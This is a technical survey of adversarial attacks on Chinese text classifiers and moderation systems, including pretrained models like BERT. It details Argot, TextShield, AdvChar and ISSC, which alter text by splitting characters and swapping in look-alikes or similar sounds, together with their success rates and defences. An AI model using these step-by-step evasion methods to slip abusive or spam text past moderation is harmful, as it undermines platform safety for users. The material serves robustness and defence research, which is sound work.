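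A model combines the tokens of a sentence, so a few altered characters can change how it represents the whole sentence. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates this with BGE-M3, which converts a sentence into one embedding. The paper compares an offensive nine-character sentence with three altered versions, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Splitting three characters gave a score of 0.67. Cross-script substitution, which writes components with similar symbols from other scripts, gave 0.58. For example, it replaces 加 ("add") with カロ, the Japanese katakana for *ka* and *ro*. Extreme splitting, which took apart five characters, gave 0.54.

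These numbers come from a single sentence, and Wang and colleagues give no scores for a paraphrase or an unrelated sentence, so it is hard to judge how large a drop to 0.67 is. BGE-M3 receives character codes rather than pictures, so its scores measure how much the alteration changes the model's embedding of the sentence, although Wang and colleagues treat them as evidence of low visual similarity. A reader might find the three versions harder or easier to read than the scores suggest.

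### Embeddings built from components

From 2014 on, several research groups tried to include information about the internal structure of characters in embeddings. Characters that share a component often have related meanings, so a model might transfer what it has learned about common characters to rare ones. The groups wanted to improve results on ordinary text, not to make models robust to deliberate alteration.

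In 2014, Yaming Sun and colleagues used radicals to guide the training of character embeddings. In *Component-Enhanced Chinese Character Embeddings* (2015), Li, Li and colleagues added components to the two standard methods of training embeddings, CBOW (which predicts a character from its neighbours) and skip-gram (which predicts the neighbours from the character). They attached to each neighbouring character a list of up to two components, with the radical first. They converted 24 components from the shape they take inside a character to their full form, such as 氵 to 水 ("water"), so that 池 ("pond") and 水 would share a component.

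They then classified 8,826 news titles into four subjects, using embeddings of character pairs. For CBOW, components raised the F1 score by 11 to 15 points in every subject, for example from 36.4 to 51.3 for healthcare. For skip-gram, the gains ranged from 3 to 10 points. Part of CBOW's larger gain may come from character order rather than components, because the new version preserves the order of the neighbouring characters, which ordinary CBOW discards. Li and colleagues also attribute some of the gain to order.

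They also report consistent improvement on a second test, which compared the similarity of embeddings with that of words in a thesaurus. In their figures for single characters, however, skip-gram improved in only three of the 12 thesaurus categories and got worse in the other nine, while CBOW improved in 10.

Later results were mixed as well. In 2016, Rongchao Yin and colleagues added an embedding for each character's radical to CWE. When Su and Lee rebuilt that model, its agreement with human ratings of word similarity was 0.38 on one test, against 0.52 for plain CBOW. They did not have the original code, and they suspect the failure came from words whose meaning doesn't follow from their characters, which the original model treated separately. In *Dual Long Short-Term Memory Networks for Sub-Character Representation Learning* (2017), component embeddings improved word segmentation by up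 to 0.7% on one collection and made it slightly worse on a smaller one. Entirely replacing the character embeddings with component embeddings lowered performance by only 0.1 to 0.3%.

The most interesting models for split text represent a character only by its components. *Radical-level Ideograph Encoder for RNN-based Sentiment Analysis of Chinese and Japanese* (2017) describes a sentiment classifier that has a fixed number of slots for each character, fills them with the embeddings of its components in order, and fills any remaining slots with zeros. With three slots, 树 would fill them with 木, 又 and 寸. In the split form 木又寸, each piece would fill one slot and leave two empty, so the model would receive the same three embeddings spread over three characters. A model with character embeddings receives nothing that links 树 to its pieces. The paper's method does not settle whether the shared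 embeddings would be enough for the classifier to read 木又寸 as "tree".

Component embeddings help less with look-alikes. 好 and 妤 both contain 女, but so do 妈 ("mother") and 姐 ("elder sister"), so a component embedding would draw 妤 towards words for women and still distinguish 子 from 予. This is misleading when 妤 stands for 好, but radicals are useful when the writer means the unfamiliar character itself. *Exploiting Multiple Embeddings for Chinese Named Entity Recognition* (2019) uses them to help a program find names that contain characters absent from its training data. Radicals are a good hint in names because parents and business owners favour characters with components such as metal, wood or water and avoid those for disease and death.

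### Embeddings built from pictures

Su and Lee used images of characters to avoid having to choose one way of dividing characters into components. They drew 8,780 traditional characters at 60 by 60 pixels and trained an autoencoder on them, a network that compresses each image into a list of 512 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from that list. The lists for characters with the same components clustered together. They then added these lists to the embeddings that CWE learns.

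The gains depended on whether characters contribute to a word's meaning. Analogies between family words, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", improved from 47% correct to 52% with CBOW and from 54% to 57% with skip-gram. Analogies about capitals and cities, whose names rarely get their meaning from their characters, hardly changed. Embeddings learned from the pictures alone answered fewer than 4% of the analogies correctly. Su and Lee call their overall results "ordinary" and suspect that a word's context matters more than its shape.

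They also found cases where shape did harm. The words 山峰 ("mountain peak") and 蜂蜜 ("honey") share only the component 夆, which appears in 峰 and 蜂, but one version of their method raised the similarity of the two words from 0.08 to 0.11.

Dai and Cai tested pictures of characters on two other tasks, changing only the embeddings and keeping the prediction network the same. One task was inserting word boundaries into Chinese text, scored by F1. The other was predicting the next character, scored by perplexity. A perplexity of 48 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely characters, so lower is better.

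| Embedding | Word boundaries, Peking University text (F1) | Word boundaries, Microsoft text (F1) | Next character (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned for each character | 95.36 | 97.29 | 47.53 |
| Computed from the picture | 94.81 | 97.03 | 55.51 |
| Sum of both | 96.15 | 97.43 | 47.75 |

Adding pictures of the characters slightly improved the model's ability to find word boundaries but did not help it predict the next character. In next-character prediction, training had shrunk the numbers that came from the pictures, so the pictures had little effect on its predictions.

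Dai and Cai tested the sum of both embeddings because they expected a difficulty with pictures. Pairs such as 土 and 士, or 人 ("person") and 入 ("enter"), look almost the same but mean different things, so a model that identifies characters by appearance may confuse them. Training on ordinary text rewards a model only for telling look-alikes apart, but to read adversarial text it also has to recognise that 周未 stands for 周末.

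Later models made more use of character images. *Glyce* (2019) combined images of modern characters with images of historical scripts, such as inscriptions on ancient bronzes, and trained the network to recognise characters as a side task. It reports consistent gains over models without images in tasks from word segmentation to sentence classification. *GlyphCRM* (2021) describes a pretrained model that has no learned embeddings for individual characters and computes all its representations from grayscale images. Such a model can represent any character that a font can render, including characters absent from its training data.

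The first evidence that images of characters protect a classifier came from English. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on images of letters and replaced letters in the test texts with look-alikes. Their classifier lost less accuracy than a standard one and was equally good on unaltered text. Adding altered texts to the training data made it more robust, but its accuracy on Yelp reviews still fell by up to 15%. Liu and colleagues attribute part of that drop to replacements that did not resemble the original letter. In *Argot*, Zhang and colleagues tested Chinese classifiers with added glyph features against their own attack.

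### What large models have learned about components

The training text of large language models includes dictionaries and language lessons that describe how characters are built. Wu, Stratos and Xu (2024), in *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, tested how much of this the models had learned. They compiled the components, strokes and stroke counts of 14,648 characters, and the layout of 4,651 of them, then questioned about twenty models from 2023 and 2024. Those models are now well behind the best available, so the scores are better evidence of the pattern of errors than of present ability.

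When Wu and colleagues asked for a character's components in order, the models often got the first one right but almost never the rest. Claude 3, without an image, named the first component correctly for 70% of characters and the second for 6%. GPT-4 scored 58% and 6%, and Qwen-7B, a smaller open model, scored 17% and 1%. The first component often indicates meaning, as 艹 ("grass") does in 花 ("flower"), so a model could produce it from the character's meaning, without any information about its structure.

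The reverse task, which is close to undoing a split, was to name the character formed by given components in given positions. GPT-4 got 39% right and Claude 3 got 40%, while all but one of the open models scored below 4%. The task differs from reading altered text because the models were told that the pieces formed a character and how they were arranged, whereas a reader of 木又寸 has to work that out. But a reader who sees 木又寸 in a sentence about planting has context that the questions lacked.

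Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of a particular task, raised GPT-3.5's score on this reverse task from 17% to 72%. It did not help with naming the components of a given character, where the score for the first component fell from 52% to 4%. Wu and colleagues note that the reverse task used more common characters, and suggest that the rarer and more complex characters in the naming task may explain the drop.

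Models were also poor at identifying the layout of characters. Wu and colleagues gave them eight layout types to choose from, such as left-right and top-bottom. Always choosing the most common type would have earned an F1 score of 52.9. GPT-4 scored 35.4 without an image, and the best general model, Baidu's Ernie-4, scored 54.3 with one. PIXEL, a small model that reads text as images, scored 84.6 after fine-tuning, although its original training text was entirely English.

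In another experiment, Wu and colleagues asked models to label a word's part of speech, using components to work out unfamiliar words. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 improved from 62.6 to 69.9 when it had to find the components itself, and to 73.5 when the question supplied them. Baidu's smaller ERNIE-Lite did not improve when it had to find the components itself, but rose from 30.4 to 41.3 when given the correct ones. ERNIE-Lite seems to have been limited by weak knowledge of how characters are built, rather than by an inability to use that knowledge.

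Giving models an image of the character helped some of them but introduced other errors. Ernie-4 and Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, often mistook dense characters, and characters that differed by a single stroke, for more common ones of similar shape. Ernie-4 also often failed to detect any character in the image when the character was rare. Mistaking a character for a more common one could by chance restore the intended word when a writer has used 妤 for 好, but it is a risk for moderation systems that receive text as images.

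### Models that read text as pixels

Some recent language models entirely replace character embeddings with pictures. Xiang and Guan (2026), in *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling*, trained two versions of a model to predict the next character in Chinese news. One received character numbers, as is usual, and the other a small picture of each character. After about 8,200 training examples, the version with pictures of 8 by 8 pixels predicted 12.3% of characters correctly, compared with 5.8% for the other. By the end of training, both predicted about 39% correctly.

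Xiang and Guan attribute the early lead to pictures providing a useful starting point. Early in training, characters with the same radical had an average similarity of 0.27 in the picture version and about 0.002 in the other. Later, both versions learned which characters occur together, and visual resemblance no longer added anything. This may explain why developers of ordinary language models have seen little reason to include it.

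They also tested eight pairs of easily confused characters early in training. In a sentence about shoes getting muddy in the rain, for instance, the model had to prefer 土 ("earth") to 士. The picture version chose correctly for six pairs and the other version for three. The test measures whether a model can write the right character after correct text, not whether it understands a sentence that already contains the wrong one.

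In a second study, *One Image, No Tokens*, Xiang and Guan (2026) drew 256 characters as a single image, in a 16 by 16 grid, so that the model could relate characters across the whole page. This version reached a peak accuracy of 42.9%, compared with 35.5% for a version that used character numbers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images as well as Xiang and Guan suggest, because the image version also had two extra training tasks, including identifying the character in each square. For both versions, they replaced everything outside the 3,000 most frequent symbols with the unknown token, so the study provides little evidence about rare characters.

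To test robustness, Xiang and Guan covered some of the characters in the training texts, painting the squares grey in the image version. After ten rounds of training, the image version was more accurate than the other with 5% of characters covered (33.1% against 30.2%) and with 10% covered (29.0% against 26.4%), but less accurate with 20% covered (20.9% against 26.7%). They measured accuracy on undamaged text, so the experiment shows how well the two versions learn from damaged examples. A grey square is also a poor substitute for a look-alike, which keeps nearly all of the original shape.

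Hu and colleagues trained MIXAR, which reads and writes text as images, on eight languages, including Chinese, but tested it on look-alikes only in English. They replaced letters in English test questions with near-identical symbols from other scripts. With a tenth of the letters replaced, MIXAR models kept between 54% and 83% of their original accuracy, while comparable models with tokenizers kept between 26% and 56%. All of the models had low accuracy even on the unaltered questions. With a fifth of the letters replaced, the largest MIXAR model answered 11.4% of the questions in one test correctly, against 8.0% and 4.2% for the models with tokenizers. Its accuracy also dropped sharply when the look-alikes came from fonts absent from its training data.

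Neither *One Image, No Tokens* nor MIXAR tested Chinese look-alikes, and the English results may not carry over. Hu and colleagues chose replacement letters that leave the picture almost unchanged, so a model that reads pixels receives nearly the same input. But 未 and 末 differ in two visible strokes, and 好 and 妤 differ in half of the character. MIXAR also reads Chinese at only 32 by 32 pixels per character. Hu and colleagues say this loses fine stroke detail, and they blame that loss for the smaller model's poor results in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The lost detail might make 未 and 末 easier to confuse, which could help with altered text but would hurt with ordinary text.

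## The first automated attacks, 2019 to 2020

Spammers mostly altered characters by hand. In 2019 and 2020, researchers wrote programs to do it automatically, which let them test a classifier on thousands of texts. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) introduced VIPER, which picks characters at random and replaces them with their closest look-alikes. It needs no linguistic knowledge, so it applies easily to many languages, and it reduced performance on language-processing tasks by up to 82%. But because it picks characters at random, many of its changes hardly affect the result.

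Argot alters only the words that most affect the classifier's output. Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied whether attacks on English could be transferred to Chinese, although a Chinese journal had published a method for attacking sentiment classifiers in 2019. Li, Du and colleagues (2020) wrote in *TextShield* that they knew of no automatic black-box attack designed for Chinese. They adapted an English one to test their defence.

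### How Argot chooses what to alter

Argot needs only the classifier's label and its confidence in every possible label. It first cuts the text into words with jieba, a free segmentation program. It then deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text, and records how far the confidence in the original label falls. The words that cause the largest falls count as important, and the program alters only these, to keep the text readable. It tries five alterations on each:

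| Alteration | What Argot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sound | Replaces the word with one pronounced the same or nearly the same | 种 (*zhong*) becomes 总 (*zong*) |
| Look-alike | Replaces characters with similar-looking ones | 清 becomes 请 |
| Splitting | Writes a character's components side by side | 树 becomes 木又寸 |
| Shuffling | Changes the order of the characters in a word | 公园 becomes 园公 |
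| Synonym | Replaces the word with one of similar meaning | 漂亮 ("pretty") becomes 美丽 ("beautiful") |

"Nearly the same" covers the pairs that people often confuse when typing pinyin, such as *z* and *zh* or *in* and *ing*.

The program submits each altered text to the classifier and stops when one receives a different label. If none does, it keeps the one that lowered the classifier's confidence most and starts another round from that text. A 50-word text with ten important words would need 50 queries to rank the words and up to 50 more for each round.

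The invented review classifier from the previous section can illustrate this. It averages the scores of the characters, subtracts 0.5, and labels the review positive if the result is above zero. We use this result in place of the confidence. 很好用很好 ("very easy to use, very good") starts at 0.44, and a segmentation program might cut it into 很 / 好用 / 很 / 好. Deleting the final 好 lowers the result to 0.175, deleting 好用 lowers it to 0.3, and deleting either 很 raises it to 0.625, so the final 好 is the most important word. Shuffling can't change a one-character word, which leaves four alterations: replacing 好 with the look-alike 妤, splitting it into 女 and 子, replacing it with the similar-sounding 号 ("number"), or replacing it with the synonym 棒 ("great"). As before, 妤, 女 and 子 score 0. We give 号 a score of 0 and 棒 a score of 1.8.

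| Alteration | Text | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sound | 很好用很号 | 0.04 | positive |
| Look-alike | 很好用很妤 | 0.04 | positive |
| Splitting | 很好用很女子 | −0.05 | negative |
| Synonym | 很好用很棒 | 0.40 | positive |

Argot would stop at the split version, which succeeds only because the extra character lowers the average. Without that character, Argot would start a second round from one of the texts that scored 0.04, alter the other 好, and reach −0.36.

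The search is guided only by the classifier's output. A human reader might take 很女子 to mean "very womanly", but the program has no step that would reject it. Readability depends entirely on the choice of alterations and how few the attack needs.

For a targeted attack, Argot maximises the rise in confidence in the chosen label instead of the fall in confidence in the original label. Targeted attacks are harder when there are more than two labels, because confidence lost by the original label can go to a label other than the chosen one.

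### Generating look-alikes and splits

To find a look-alike, Argot changes one component at a time. Suppose the character is 清, with the components 氵 and 青. Replacing 氵 gives characters such as 请, 情 and 晴, and replacing 青 gives characters such as 江 and 河. Deleting 氵 leaves 青. The program also tries adding a component, which would turn 青 into 清.

If a character has *k* components and the program's list has *N*, there are *k*(*N* − 1) replacements, *k* deletions and *N* additions, or (*k* + 1)*N* combinations. For 清, which has two components, and the 560 components of the 1997 standard, that makes 1,680. Most are not real characters, and a checking function discards them. The Siamese network then scores the rest for similarity to 清, and Argot uses the highest-scoring one.

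The procedure sets no minimum similarity, so a character without a close look-alike is replaced with a poor match. The checking function receives a set of components without their layout, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how it chooses when the same components can form different characters, as 木 and 口 can form 杏 ("apricot") or 呆 ("dull"). For simple characters, the result depends on the component list. If the list leaves 末 undivided, the program can replace it with 未, its closest look-alike, only if 未 is also on the list. Otherwise it has to use a character such as 沫 ("foam") or 抹 ("wipe"), which adds a component to 末.

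Later attacks kept the general idea. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also use a neural network that compares the shapes of characters, a dictionary, and a language model that proposes words to fit the context. They test their attack on BERT.

Splitting needs no similarity score, since Argot can look up the components directly. Zhang and colleagues split only left-right and partly enclosed characters, which confuse readers less because their components mostly stay in reading order. This makes the texts more readable but excludes top-bottom characters such as 忘 and 想, fully enclosed ones such as 国, and those that do not divide, such as 末. Nuo and colleagues also used splitting in WordChange, another 2020 attack on Chinese text classifiers.

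### Success rates

For the non-targeted attack, Zhang and colleagues collected 15,471 negative and 16,188 positive reviews of hotels, books and electronic products. They trained classifiers on 80% of them and used the rest for validation. The reviews averaged about 80 characters.

The researchers attacked two kinds of neural network, each in a character-based and a word-based version. A convolutional network (CNN) detects informative short sequences anywhere in the text. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the text in order and updates a memory as it goes.

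| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Success rate | Characters altered | Seconds per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based CNN | 89% | 93.73% | 14% | 0.28 |
| Word-based CNN | 90% | 98.31% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Character-based LSTM | 90% | 99.73% | 13% | 0.39 |
| Word-based LSTM | 90% | 99.05% | 9% | 0.58 |

For an average review, Argot altered between 7 and 11 characters and took between 17 and 46 seconds. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they excluded reviews that the classifier had already mislabelled. Even if they counted all of those as successes, the success rates would change little. For the character-based CNN, the rate on correctly labelled reviews would be about 93.0% instead of 93.7%.

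The targeted attack used news articles from the THUNews collection in five classes: current affairs, education, finance, society and sports. Each class had 25,000 training articles and 5,000 validation articles, averaging about 1,000 characters. Argot had to get articles from each class misclassified as each of the other four, giving 20 combinations. Zhang and colleagues attacked only the CNNs in this test and report an average success rate of 98.73%, with 12.25% of characters altered.

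Argot had to alter far more characters to attack the character-based CNN than the word-based one. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the paper's figures give a success rate of 99.4% against the word-based CNN with 4.8% of characters altered, and 98.0% against the character-based CNN with 19.8% altered.

The hardest change of class was from education to sports. Against the character-based CNN, Argot succeeded on 84% of articles and altered 37% of their characters, or about 370 in an article of average length. That is a lot for a reader to correct, and Yang and colleagues later kept their average below 30% so that the text stayed readable. Argot altered only 10% of characters to move an article from current affairs to society. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those two classes overlap, while education and sports are very different.

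The Argot paper concludes that character-based models are generally more robust than word-based ones. Its success rates don't fully support this, because Argot did slightly better against the character-based LSTM than against the word-based one. The stronger evidence is that Argot altered a larger share of characters when attacking the character-based version of both networks. The conclusion also fits the fact that a word-based model loses a whole word when one of its characters changes.

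Zhang and colleagues also lowered the limit on alterations from 45% of characters to 15%. The attack's success rate fell but stayed relatively high. In a small reader study, most volunteers found the altered texts readable.

### How much look-alikes contributed

Similar-sounding words made up the largest share of the alterations in Argot's successful texts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many possible replacements. Look-alikes and shuffling also had large shares, while splitting and synonyms had smaller ones.

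Look-alikes were more important against character-based models, and shuffling was more important against word-based ones. Zhang and colleagues say only that the models rely on different features, but the embeddings suggest a more specific reason. A character-based model looks up the same two embeddings for 园公 as for 公园, in a different order, while a word-based model has no embedding for 园公 and loses the word. A look-alike always changes the embedding that a character-based model looks up.

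The success rates of 93.73% to 99.73% are for all five alterations together, so they don't measure how vulnerable the classifiers were to changes of shape alone. At every step, Argot could instead use a similar-sounding word, a shuffled word or a synonym. The shares don't measure this vulnerability either, because they count how often the program picked an alteration, not how often the attack would have failed without it. The categories also overlap. 请 for 清 comes from the look-alike generator, but it sounds almost the same. In the journal version of the paper, Liu and colleagues tried each alteration separately and found similar sounds and look-alikes the most effective, though neither was as successful as the combination.

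Zhang and colleagues give one figure for look-alikes alone, from a test of a possible defence. Using only look-alikes, Argot had an average success rate of 80.1%. Adding glyph features, numbers that represent the shape of each character, to the classifiers' input lowered the rate to 77.7%. A similar defence with pinyin features lowered the success rate from 70.1% to 65.4%. The lower initial rate in the pinyin test suggests that the attack there used only similar sounds. If so, look-alikes were more effective on their own, even though Argot chose them less often when it could combine alterations.

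The paper does not explain why the glyph features produced a fall of only 2.4 percentage points. One possible reason is that a classifier trained on ordinary reviews doesn't learn to treat look-alikes as the same word, even when it has information about their shape. Another is that Argot can move on to the next important word if the features protect one.

### The alterations that users make

Argot's designers based their alterations on the properties of Chinese, while Li and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University or Alibaba, started from the alterations malicious users were already making. From platforms such as the microblogging service Weibo and the online marketplace Taobao, they collected 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic texts with at least one altered word. Native speakers marked each altered word and assigned it to a category. Six categories covered over 98% of the samples: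 splitting, traditional forms, look-alikes, similar sounds, insertion and conversion to pinyin. Insertion puts a meaningless symbol or letter inside a word, as in 公&园 for 公园. Conversion to pinyin writes the word in Roman letters, as in *gong yuan*, sometimes with a deliberate misspelling.

Users also combined these, for example by inserting a letter between two look-alikes.

Insertion and conversion to pinyin were by far the most common, and traditional forms were the rarest. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the first two are easy to produce, while a moderation service can easily convert traditional characters back before classifying a text. Users therefore relied less on alterations that depend on shape. The sample may understate look-alikes, however, because annotators can mark only the alterations they notice, and they are more likely to miss 未 written for 末 than a symbol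 in the middle of a word.

An advertisement on WeChat combines several kinds of alteration by writing 茄莪薇芯 for 加我微信 ("add me on WeChat"). The first three characters are the originals with the grass component 艹 on top, and two of them, 茄 ("aubergine") and 莪, are usually pronounced differently from 加 and 我. The last, 芯 ("core"), also has 艹 but resembles 信 only in sound. Adding a component is one of the three operations in Argot's look-alike generator, but Argot picks the best look-alike for each character separately, so it would give all four the same component only by chance. The repeated 艹 in the advertisement probably helps readers, who can ignore it once they notice the pattern.

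### TextShield's attack and defence

To test their defence, Li and colleagues adapted TextBugger, an attack on English text that several of them had published in 2019. Like Argot, it ranks words by their effect on the classifier's confidence and tries several alterations on the important ones. For Chinese, they replaced its alterations with the six they had found among users. They limited the attack to four altered words per text and required the altered text to score at least 0.75 for similarity in meaning to the original, as measured by a separate model.

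The targets were two character-based classifiers, a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM. For each of two tasks, detecting abuse and detecting pornography, Li and colleagues collected 10,000 toxic and 10,000 normal texts and trained the classifiers on 80% of them. The texts averaged about 40 characters. Annotators had confirmed that none contained altered words, so the classifiers were trained only on unaltered text, as in the StoneSkipping experiments.

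The first of TextShield's three stages is a translation model that converts altered Chinese back to ordinary Chinese. Li and colleagues trained it on two million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task, half from film reviews and half from the toxic texts. They altered the sentences in the same ways as the attack.

In the second stage, the program represents each character by three embeddings. One comes from the contexts in which the character occurs, one from its pinyin, and one from a small convolutional network that processes a 24-by-24-pixel image of the character. Li and colleagues trained this network together with the classifier, so it learned features of shape that help detect toxic text.

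The third stage combines the three kinds of embedding. In early fusion, the program joins them before the classifier processes them. In intermediate fusion, each kind passes through its own network, and the program then joins the results.

The table shows the results for abuse detection. The attack had access to the complete defended system and could adapt to it. Li and colleagues attacked only texts that the system had classified correctly. The last two columns show the detection rate for real abusive texts in which users had made a single alteration.

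| Defence | Attack success, CNN | Attack success, LSTM | Detection rate, CNN | Detection rate, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 89.1% | 48.8% | 35.0% |
| Three embeddings, early fusion | 68.7% | 72.6% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| Three embeddings, intermediate fusion | 62.2% | 55.5% | 71.4% | 63.1% |
| Translation only | 37.5% | 45.0% | 85.7% | 80.1% |
| Translation and intermediate fusion | 21.9% | 23.8% | 92.2% | 89.2% |

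The embeddings lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points. This result isn't comparable with the 2.4 points that Zhang and colleagues measured for glyph features, because TextShield added pinyin as well as shape, and the attack used insertions, pinyin and traditional forms as well as look-alikes. Li and colleagues did not test the glyph embedding separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

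Translation raised the detection rate more than the embeddings did, both against the automated attack and on texts that users had altered. The user-altered texts are the fairer test, because translation's training pairs contained the same six kinds of alteration as the automated attack. Translation restored more than 60% of insertions, but fewer than 20% of similar-sounding replacements in abusive texts. Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't need to restore every word, because one or two are often enough for a correct classification.

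Ordinary spelling correction was again of little use. On abusive texts that users had altered, Pycorrector raised the word error rate, which measures the changes needed to restore the original text, from 0.292 to 0.319. The translation model lowered it to 0.122. Pycorrector also reduced the CNN's accuracy in abuse detection on unaltered texts from 88% to 84%, partly because it treated toxic words as misspellings and changed them. The full TextShield defence kept accuracy on unaltered texts within two percentage points of its original level.

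For each undefended classifier, Li and colleagues also generated 1,000 texts that deceived it, then submitted them to the defended version. With intermediate fusion, 37.1% of these texts still deceived the CNN in abuse detection, compared with 62.2% when the attack could query the defended system and adapt. A defence tested only on texts made for another model can therefore look much stronger than it is.

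The attack altered an average of 2.19 words per text against the undefended CNN and 1.93 against the CNN with translation and intermediate fusion. These averages cover only successful attacks. Those that succeeded against the full defence were mostly on longer texts, which the translation model handles less well, so fewer alterations were enough. The lower average therefore does not show that the defended classifier was weaker.

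## Attacks on pretrained models, translators and moderation services, 2020 to 2024

Argot and the attack in TextShield fooled small networks trained for a single task on labelled texts. By 2020, many developers were instead starting from a pretrained model such as BERT and fine-tuning it on their own labelled texts. Google trained BERT on a large body of ordinary text to fill in hidden units from the context on both sides. In the Chinese version, those units are single characters.

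Pretraining could in principle help a model work out the intended character from context. A model that can fill the gap in 周_我们去公园种树 has learned that 末 fits there and 未 does not. But fine-tuning rewards the model only for labelling ordinary texts correctly, which does not encourage it to use context in this way.

### Choosing characters by their embeddings

An early attack on Chinese BERT classifiers ignored the shape of characters altogether. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, describe a white-box method called AdvChar. It adds a shift, *e*, to the embeddings of the text and adjusts it step by step to minimise

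‖*e*‖ + *c* × *g*

Here ‖*e*‖ is the size of the shift, *c* is a weight, and *g* measures how far the classifier still is from making a mistake. In a non-targeted attack, *g* is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, and it stops falling once a wrong label leads by a set margin. At each of up to 100 steps, the program replaces every character with the one whose embedding is nearest to the shifted embedding. Because the shift is small, most characters stay the same.

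On news headlines in 14 categories, AdvChar reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 0% by changing an average of 1.6 characters. On descriptions of financial accounts on WeChat, which averaged 94 characters, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 0% with an average of 2.6 changes. Replacing two or three random characters with random others succeeded on only 4% of the headlines and 0.6% of the descriptions. BERT was therefore robust to arbitrary errors, and the attack worked because it found the few characters on which the label depended.

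In one example from Wang and colleagues, changing one character in a crime headline to Yu, part of a celebrity's name, moved the headline from society news to entertainment. In the training data, that name appeared only in entertainment news. In another example, changing the last character in the name of an investment platform to *qi*, which is common in descriptions of oil and gas products, moved the account to another financial category. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers rely on such cues without understanding the sentence.

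The replacements need not look or sound like the originals, so the results don't measure how often a suitable look-alike exists for the characters that matter. A reader may also take the replacements for different names instead of misprints. The correct category usually stays the same, but part of the meaning may be lost.

The altered texts also worked against BERT classifiers with different parameters, though less well. Accuracy fell to 57% on the headlines and 55% on the descriptions. Texts from targeted attacks lowered it further, to 49% and 14%. They contained about two to three times as many altered characters, which may account for much of the difference.

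### Argot against pretrained models

Liu and colleagues tested Argot, with all five of its alterations, against five pretrained models in the journal version of their paper. Unlike the other four, ChineseBERT received the shape and pronunciation of each character during pretraining.

| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Success rate | Characters altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.7% | 81.5% | 37% |
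| BERT, trained on hidden whole words | 94.6% | 81.2% | 32% |
| The same, with more training text | 94.8% | 80.1% | 33% |
| RoBERTa, trained the same way | 94.7% | 78.1% | 39% |
| ChineseBERT | 94.9% | 77.0% | 39% |

Argot had succeeded on 94% to 99.7% of reviews against the older networks. It changed 9% to 14% of the characters to fool those networks and 32% to 39% to fool the pretrained ones, which in an 80-character review is about 10 characters and about 30. A text with a third of its characters changed is much less likely to remain readable, so the success rate alone understates the improvement from pretraining. Liu and colleagues call that improvement "quite limited", but their judgement leaves out the number of characters changed.

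ChineseBERT's information about the shape and sound of characters gave it little protection against Argot. Argot's success rate was only 1.1 percentage points lower against ChineseBERT than against RoBERTa, which has no such information, and Argot altered the same share of characters against both models. Adding glyph features to a CNN also had only a small effect in the original Argot experiments.

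Liu and colleagues also gave Argot a white-box version for the older networks. It calculates how strongly the classifier's confidence responds to small changes in each embedding, instead of deleting words one at a time. They conclude that this raises the success rate and reduces the number of alterations, but their figures support this only for character-based models. Against the character-based CNN, success rose from 93.7% to 99.7% and the share of altered characters fell from 14% to 10%. Against the word-based CNN, success fell slightly, from 98.3% to 97.9%, and the share of altered characters rose from 9% to 13%. One reason may be that replacing a word changes its embedding far more than the small changes used in the calculation.

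### A code for sound and shape

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks*, changed both the choice of replacements and the order in which the attack makes them. Their method, ISSC, describes each character by a code of 11 symbols. The codes for 骛 ("gallop") and 鹜 ("duck"), both pronounced *wù*, differ only in the last symbol:

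| Character | Sound | Layout | Corners | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 骛 | 5J04 | 2 | 18127 | C |
| 鹜 | 5J04 | 2 | 18127 | E |

The sound part covers the initial consonant, the rest of the syllable and the tone. The shape part starts with a symbol for the layout, here top-bottom. The next five symbols come from the four-corner method, an old dictionary index that assigns a digit to the type of stroke in each corner and adds a fifth to separate characters that would otherwise match. The last symbol is the number of strokes, with letters for numbers above nine, so C is 12 and E is 14.

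The program compares two characters by finding the longest run of symbols that their codes share, separately for sound and shape. 骛 and 鹜 share all four symbols for sound and six of the seven for shape. Because the measure counts both sound and shape, it will favour pairs like this over pairs like 未 (*wèi*) and 末 (*mò*), which look alike but sound different. The program splits the text into words with jieba and lists the words with the most similar codes as possible replacements.

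In one example, *Expanding Scope* compares its attack with two earlier ones, ISSC and Argot. The original text reports that the Central Meteorological Observatory (中央气象台) has issued a storm forecast. ISSC replaced 气 with 乞 ("beg"), which is similar in both shape and sound. Argot replaced 象 with 豚 ("piglet"), which is similar only in shape. The paper's own attack replaced 气 with 其 ("its"), which is similar only in sound. Each single-character change switched the classifier's label from mainland politics to Hong Kong and Macau politics, with 76% or 77% confidence. The type of resemblance made almost no difference to the classifier, though it may matter a great deal to a reader.

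### Searching as word importance changes

Many attacks rank the words by importance once and then alter them in that order. But altering one word can change how much another matters. In 不难用 ("not hard to use"), for example, 不 ("not") reverses the meaning of 难 ("hard"). Once an attack alters 难, 不 may no longer have a meaning to reverse, so its original rank may be wrong.

ISSC avoids a fixed order by working on 40 altered versions of the text at once. In each version, it first replaces one random word. It then scores every version:

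score = (1 − *P*) − 0.5 × *ρ*

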